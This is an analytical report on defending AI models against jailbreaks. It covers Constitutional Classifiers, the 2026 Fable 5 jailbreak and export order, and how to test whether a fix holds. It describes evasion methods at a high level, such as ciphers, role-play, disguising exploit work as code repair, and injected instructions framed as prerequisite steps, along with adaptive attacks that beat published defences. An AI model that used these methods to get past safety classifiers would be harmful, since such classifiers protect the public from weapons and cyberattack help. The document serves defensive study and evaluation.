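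The tests used harmful requests that did not appear in training. Half of the design measured attacks of the same form as the examples. The other half used a changed form, as a real attacker might after a repair. In the cipher tests, for instance, the defence had examples in two simple codes and then faced Morse code. The researchers reported the relative fall in success:

reduction = 1 − (success rate after the repair ÷ success rate before it)

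Retraining the classifier on one example of each kind of attack reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same form and by 93.6% for attacks of a changed form.

Peng and colleagues compared this with four other defences. In one, an LLM wrote text patterns that matched the reported attacks and their variants. These patterns worked very well against the same form of attack but much worse against the changed form, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI's filter for repeated tokens. The researchers also retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, and 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants.

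The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The researchers measured this on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless half of the training data. They acknowledge that the classifier may have just become better at recognising that collection. A vendor should therefore expect more false positives among its own users than this test found.

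The changed attacks were also a fairly easy test, because the researchers did not adapt them to the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it. A vendor also has to learn of a jailbreak before it can respond, and the New York Times reports that some people keep theirs secret for this reason. Even a fast repair comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. The method is better suited to stopping dangerous projects that need many answers over days or weeks, because the vendor has time to notice and block the technique.

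### Starting from a description of harmful content

Some of the same researchers then helped Anthropic build a filter that can block jailbreaks before anyone reports them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training the filter from a "constitution", a written list of what it should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. An LLM writes thousands of example requests and answers covering both allowed and blocked content. Software then translates and rewords them and puts them into the style of known jailbreaks. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add to the list and generate new training data.

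The system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and estimated after each token whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful:

stop at token t if P(harmful answer | tokens 1 to t) > threshold

The second classifier is the main protection against adversarial suffixes. A suffix can make the model comply, but a harmful answer in plain language looks much the same however the attacker obtained it.

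The threshold determines how many harmless answers the system also stops. Anthropic set a very strict threshold in a prototype and invited people to attack the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one technique that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it.

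One apparent success came from a bug in ordinary code, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The software could still deliver up to 128 more tokens to the user after the second classifier flagged an answer.

Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results:

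| | Claude without the classifiers | With the classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The rise in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that it was more noticeable for people asking about chemistry, a difference that an average over all users doesn't show. A chemistry student is much more likely to have a harmless request refused than someone who wants help with a cover letter.

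### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Together, the 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four entrants succeeded over the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. A second technique was borderline because it had to be changed for some questions and needed parts of the answer supplied in advance. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

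The result is consistent with the 4.4% figure, which came from a fixed set of prompts rather than adaptive attacks. No single way of disguising a request had worked on all the questions in the earlier automated test, but people found one in a week.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be weapon maker would have to find that out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge. In normal use, it could have watched for accounts that kept triggering them and retrained them on what those users were doing. Both points are fair, but the challenge lasted only seven days, and a determined group could take much longer.

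### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's later tests showed why disguised answers had worked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two main weaknesses. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also tell the model to answer in code, so that the answer appeared to be about something harmless. The classifier that checked answers could not recognise the code because it did not have the request that explained it.

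Anthropic therefore began by giving one classifier both the request and the answer. This "exchange classifier" reduced the rate of serious flaws by about half, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. The lighter classifier can be overcautious, since a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

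In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. If ψ_t stands for those numbers at token *t*, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *W* and *b*. The software averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word does not trigger the probe. About 5.5% of conversations go on to the second check, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier in nearly equal parts. The two make different mistakes, and the combination stopped more attacks in tests than either did alone.

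Paid testers attacked each version, trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Added computing cost, with the first generation as 100 | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
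| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The reduction is plausible, and a vendor that can run a filter with so little extra computing has little financial reason to leave it off.

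The improvement in security is less certain, because it is based on a single flaw found in the final version. If that version had been no more secure than the first generation, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats each attempt as independent, which is only roughly true. Even about 1,700 hours of testing in total was not enough to show whether the last three systems in the table differ in security.

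Anthropic reported in its post that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But by the time of this comparison, the first-generation design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Against that figure, the fall is about 32%. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Nobody in it had found one for the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with a great deal of effort and automated tools. This is a good reason to read "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" as describing only what these testers found. Anthropic also says that no AI system on the market has a perfectly robust defence.

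A jailbreak that gets through may also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguising techniques to difficult but harmless science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who cannot tell which answers are wrong would struggle to follow a long procedure. But the gap between the two techniques suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

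The classifiers in these tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Blocking help with cyberattacks, the problem behind the Fable 5 jailbreak, requires a classifier trained on different examples. Harmful requests in that area look much more like ordinary work. The New York Times reports that in April 2026 the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by telling it the attack was an authorised security test. Companies hire people to run such tests every day, so a filter that refused all such requests would also stop the people defending the network.

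## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and its new classifier

Attackers and defenders often ask an AI model for the same help with software, which makes harmful requests hard to filter. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards with what looked like a request for ordinary debugging. The US government restricted the model, and Anthropic withdrew it, then brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier.

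### The safeguards at launch

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Both products run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, while Anthropic gave Fable 5 much stricter ones so that the public could use the model for other purposes.

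Like the later Constitutional Classifiers, Fable's cyber filter had two stages, a probe followed by a separate classifier. If the filter blocked a request, the software could pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic also trained Fable to refuse dangerous requests and kept business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks that had got through.

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports tests run before the launch. The safeguards blocked every offensive task when testers made no attempt to evade them. An automated attacker with 400 turns and the ability to go back and retry after a refusal succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic said most of these tasks were simple. In a public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two techniques worked on individual tasks.

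The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days it could also get the model to take several malicious steps with tools, though it did not complete a long attack. AISI warned against measuring Fable's robustness by these times, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

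Anthropic therefore released Fable knowing that narrow jailbreaks existed, and it said so at the time. It expected the safeguards to make narrow jailbreaks unhelpful to attackers and universal ones very expensive to find.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable in the days after the launch. They gave it open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, it wrote patches, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing those patches.

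Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, gives this description in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She read the research after Anthropic asked for her opinion, and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the output could help an attacker too, because the model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, and the patch reveals where the vulnerability is.

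Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, described a demonstration that had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but she and Anthropic may be describing the same code, since one way to test a security patch is to try the attack it should stop.

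Amazon has not publicly settled the matter. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon's spokesperson told reporters only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon does not share the details.

### What the order required and what Anthropic did

Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic first. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

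Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as including "deemed" exports, which cover access given to foreign nationals inside the United States. The rule therefore applied to many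 of Anthropic's own employees.

The order left Americans in the United States free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. With more notice, it might have kept serving some customers whose nationality it could confirm.

| Date in 2026 | US government | Anthropic |
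| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Requires a licence for foreign access to either model | Suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | Exempts selected organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | Restores Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Lifts the controls on both models | Announces the new classifier |
| 1 July | | Restores Fable 5 worldwide |

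The legal basis for the order was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not say in his answer what CAISI had concluded about this jailbreak.

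### Whether the jailbreak needed a repair

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a social media post on 13 June. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks considered the jailbreak serious because it broke through the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

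Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it ran the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's code and access to those models.

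Amazon's researchers used known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities. If nearly every model can find them, the test was too easy to show what Fable's extra ability could add, and better access would not fix that. The comparison establishes that the reported output was not dangerous by the standards of mid-2026, but a similar request about harder code could still get answers that only Fable or Mythos could give. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos fairly describes what Amazon found, but it is weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker might find.

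AISI's tests partly support both sides. The institute extended a jailbreak for single questions to several steps in about two days, so a narrow jailbreak can become broader. But it did not get the model to carry out a complete attack, and it did not use Amazon's technique.

Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". She argued that defenders constantly ask the model to find, repair and test bugs, and that removing this ability would make it worse at defence. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows that many in the field shared her concern about losing the tool, but it adds little evidence about the jailbreak because, by her account, the others had not read the research.

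The letter also played down the model's abilities, describing Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Kahn adds that Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks for testing hacking ability. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the opposing argument that if people could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model could pose the sort of national security risk that would lead a government to intervene with other technologies. The order is easier to defend on that ground than on the output Amazon obtained.

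According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known technique can achieve this, and Anthropic has called it probably impossible. Holding to that standard would have kept Fable, and any other model the government considered equally capable, off the market indefinitely. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see rival models as threats because none had yet passed Mythos's level.

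The administration may have had another reason to act. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. If the suspicion did contribute to the administration's decision, changing Fable's filter would not have addressed it.

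### The new classifier

The technical talks ended in an impasse on 16 June, but Anthropic and the government then worked together on a fix. Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker.

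Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit in Anthropic's comparison. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a blocked user may receive much the same answer as before, so the fix does little to keep people from getting the output that Amazon obtained. Its main value is in preventing people from using this technique to get Fable to do things that Opus can't. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of blocking uniquely dangerous behaviour rather than all security work.

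The classifier targets a kind of behaviour instead of a fixed phrase, so it may also stop some variants of the jailbreak. But the model can still find and exploit vulnerabilities, and anyone who found a new way past the filter would be able to use that ability. When Fable was released, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks made the same point about its original safeguards, calling them "speed bumps rather than barricades" because they slow attackers down without removing the underlying ability.

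### How the safety margin works

A classifier can stop more attacks if its makers are willing to block more harmless requests. Suppose it gives each request *x* a score *s(x)*, with higher scores for requests that look more dangerous, and blocks those above a threshold τ:

block x if s(x) > τ

missed attacks = share of harmful requests with s(x) ≤ τ

false positives = share of harmless requests with s(x) > τ

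Lowering the threshold τ can only reduce the share of harmful requests the classifier misses and increase the share of harmless ones it blocks. In an invented example, 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests reach the classifier. With a high threshold, it might miss 20 harmful requests and block 50 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might miss 2 and block 900.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it chooses to block. In Fable 5 it made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. Security researchers noticed at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model would not even read a blog post that touched on security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

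The margin also limits what a small jailbreak can achieve. If an attacker makes a request look slightly safer than it is, the classifier may let through a request from the margin while still blocking the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic considers such jailbreaks minor, a technique that unlocks one harmful behaviour more serious, and a universal jailbreak the worst case.

Anthropic classed the Amazon jailbreak as minor, but its own categories make that label less clear-cut. It divides blocked requests into a margin of almost certainly harmless ones, ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence, and clearly harmful ones. Its example of an ambiguous request is finding security vulnerabilities, which is what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. The attack may therefore have gone beyond the margin, but the label is still consistent with Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak, which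 allows for some ambiguous behaviour.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's admission supports her on that point. Her stronger claim, that no meaningful fix was possible, depends on what counts as meaningful. Anthropic could block the reported technique, but in doing so it also refused some of the people the model was meant to help.

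### What the 99% figure establishes

If Anthropic measured the figure fairly, someone who repeats what Amazon's researchers did will now almost always fail, which is an improvement over the version they tested. But Anthropic has not said how many attempts the figure is based on or how much the requests differed from one another. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9%, but Anthropic claims only "over 99%" in its post.

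A different wording or approach could work much better than the original jailbreak. In the *Rapid Response* experiment, a retrained classifier was also less effective once the attacks changed form. An attacker could also split a repair job into small pieces that each look innocent.

The 99% figure also doesn't cover harmless requests. To judge the fix, an outsider would need the false-positive rate on ordinary debugging sessions as well as the block rate.

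The main outside endorsement comes from CAISI, but it is reported only by Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because this praise also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had already bypassed, it doesn't confirm that the new classifier blocks the technique 99% of the time. It also makes the 12 June order harder to understand, unless officials thought that even safeguards this strong were not enough for this model.

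Lutnick confirmed the approval, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no test results. His approval also depended on more than the classifier. According to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The government accepted this repair instead of insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but it could revisit the decision. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* explains that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

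Anthropic has promised that after significant jailbreaks it will give government testers its new safeguards to check independently. The testers' findings, if published, could be better evidence than a company's own block rate.

### Later changes to Fable's safeguards

When Anthropic restored Fable, it said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. It also opened the HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks, which could show whether the June classifier stops variants as well as the original technique. The July account by El lado del mal covers the programme's launch and scoring rules, but was published too early to include any results.

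On 7 August, by contrast, Anthropic made the biology classifier less restrictive. It had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the revised classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's tests.

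To do this, Anthropic described harmless uses in more detail in the classifier's constitution, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. People who ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should now trigger the filter much less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers in those fields gained little.

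Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas training it to better distinguish a patient's question from a weapon-maker's can reduce false positives without letting more attacks through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It gives no before-and-after rate for missed attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold. The figure also doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

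Dual-use research will remain difficult however well the classifier performs. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so their request describes something dangerous even when the classifier reads it correctly. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program addresses this by giving verified professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. A similar scheme for security professionals would address Moussouris's complaint more directly than adjusting the threshold again, and Project Glasswing already works this way for a small number of organisations.

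Anthropic promised in June to reduce the coding classifier's false positives too. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the model's safety interventions as adjusted. That is too general to show whether programmers now get fewer refusals, or whether the June classifier is as effective in the new model. Retesting Amazon's technique and its variants on Fable 5.1 would help answer the second question.

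AISI has also lost some opportunity to find problems early. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic previously gave government researchers early models, safeguards and classifier data, and changed its defences in response to their findings. AISI can still test a model after release, but by then an attacker can use any flaw it finds.

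## Testing whether a fix holds

Perplexity's fix for Comet passed Brave's last test before publication but failed the next one. Testers can make this less likely by running four tests in order and checking how the fix affects harmless requests.

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Repeats the reported attack exactly | The vendor has stopped that attack |
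| Variants | Changes the attack's wording, encoding or route | The repair covers more than the reported example |
| Adaptive attack | Gives skilled attackers details of the defence and time to work round it | Getting past the repair takes more skill or effort than those attackers could bring |
| Repeat | Runs the earlier tests again after each change to the model or product | The repair still works in the current version |
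| Harmless requests | Sends ordinary requests before and after the repair | The product is still about as useful as it was |

### Replaying the reported attack

A replay is informative only if the tester has first seen the attack succeed on the unrepaired product with the same set-up. The number of attempts needed depends on how often it succeeded then. If an attack works with probability *p* and the repair has changed nothing, *n* independent attempts will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that below 5%, the tester needs

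n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If an attack worked half the time before a fix, five failed attempts in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that its success rate has fallen, but if it worked only 1% of the time, it takes 299 failures in a row.

In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, worked with OpenAI to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

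OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, but its post does not describe the change or mention a retest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements at both companies, but gives no technical detail. There is therefore much better public evidence for the speed of the fix than for its strength.

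An attack made of several parts fails if any part fails. If testers had replayed only CAISI's whole chain, they could have approved a fix that left open a software flaw that another attack could use. Testers also need to test each part separately.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the results of running the same attack before and after a fix. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%. The test without blocking makes the 0% more convincing, because it rules out the possibility that the jailbreak had made the model incapable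 of the tasks. But the result covers only one attack, which OpenAI had used to guide the fix.

### How much a run of failures proves

Testers often report that an attack failed every time, but the true success rate can still be well above zero. After *n* independent attempts without a success, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than this, so long a run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

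| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker can also keep trying. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who keeps trying can still have good odds of success against a block rate of just over 99%, the rate Anthropic claimed for Amazon's technique on Fable 5.

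These formulas assume that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, which is often false. Trajectory Labs made its 720 unsuccessful attempts against Claude by running 72 scenarios ten times each. If every attempt were independent, the highest plausible rate would be 0.4%. But a scenario that fails once will probably fail again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. If there are *m* repeats of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, the attempts are worth about

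n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 720 attempts give as much information as about 131 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2.3%. If repeats always give the same result, the attempts give only as much as 72 independent ones, and the limit is 4.1%. Even the 4.1% limit applies only to scenarios like the ones Trajectory Labs chose, so no one could have used it to predict Rehberger's later attack.

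The 63% figure can also be too low or too high. Attackers who learn from each refusal will succeed more often, but if the vendor suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests, an attacker may never reach the hundredth attempt. An average of 1% could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do. In that case, repeating a prompt that failed would achieve nothing, but an attacker who found one that works could use it every time.

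OpenAI relies partly on the fact that real cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker had a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each of 50 steps, and the steps were independent, only 0.5% of attacks would get past all 50. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because a technique that works at one step is likely to work at the next.

### Trying variants

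A fix can pass a replay of the original attack and still fail against a slightly changed version. The ZombieAgent attack leaked data through unaltered links after OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering them, so a test with only altered links would have missed it. Someone other than the engineers who built the fix should choose some of the variants of the attack to test, and the engineers should not see those variants beforehand, because they may otherwise tailor the fix to them.

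Large collections of known attacks are useful for testing fixes, but they become less useful once a model resists nearly all of them. OpenAI scores its models from 0 to 1 on how well they resist known injections that arrive through connectors, the links to services such as email. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000, so this test no longer shows a difference between the newer models. On stronger attacks aimed at web search and tool use, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

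In Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic, injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two companies used different attacks and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison. But they show that a perfect score on one collection of attacks is little evidence of how a model will handle others.

### Letting an informed attacker adapt

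The strongest evidence against relying on a fixed set of attacks to test a defence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, choosing a method to suit each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

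The basic method is a loop in which the attacker writes several candidate prompts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the promising ones to write the next set. In one version, a program trained an LLM to write better attacks, and in another, an LLM rewrote the best attacks so far. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

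| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
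| Checks that use information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested; 95% for MELON |

Attacks had succeeded far less often in the earlier tests, which used a fixed set of attacks. Success rates there were as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't show which is best.

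Attackers did not always need to know how a defence worked. For defences that only change the prompt, the researchers found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. Attackers got round it with the common technique of presenting their own instructions as a step the model had to complete first. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model tries the same actions in both runs. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked. With those details, it produced instructions that took effect only in the real run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

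Many of the injections that got past the filters resembled routine office instructions, which was also the problem with Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. The filters already produced more false positives than the other defences, and making them stricter would have produced even more.

People did at least as well as the programs. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, counted as a group, succeeded on all of them. Because the human result is pooled, it doesn't show that a typical competitor beat the program. Still, a vendor who runs only automated attacks can miss flaws that people would find.

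Two of the defences appear in products covered earlier. Microsoft uses Spotlighting, and Google's Model Armor can screen traffic to Gemini Enterprise. Nasr and colleagues tested them on benchmarks rather than inside those products, where other controls might have stopped the attack or limited the damage. All twelve defences also depend on a model or classifier working as intended, so the results provide little evidence about repairs in ordinary code, such as turning off images in Copilot Chat.

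The strongest objection to the paper is that a real attacker would have a harder time. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave the automated attack on the filters access to each filter's confidence score. They say they wanted to find out whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. A vendor may be content with a breakable defence if breaking it is slow and conspicuous enough that the vendor can ban attackers before they succeed.

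### Repeated rounds with government testers

OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some support to that reply. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans during the tests. After AISI reported a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

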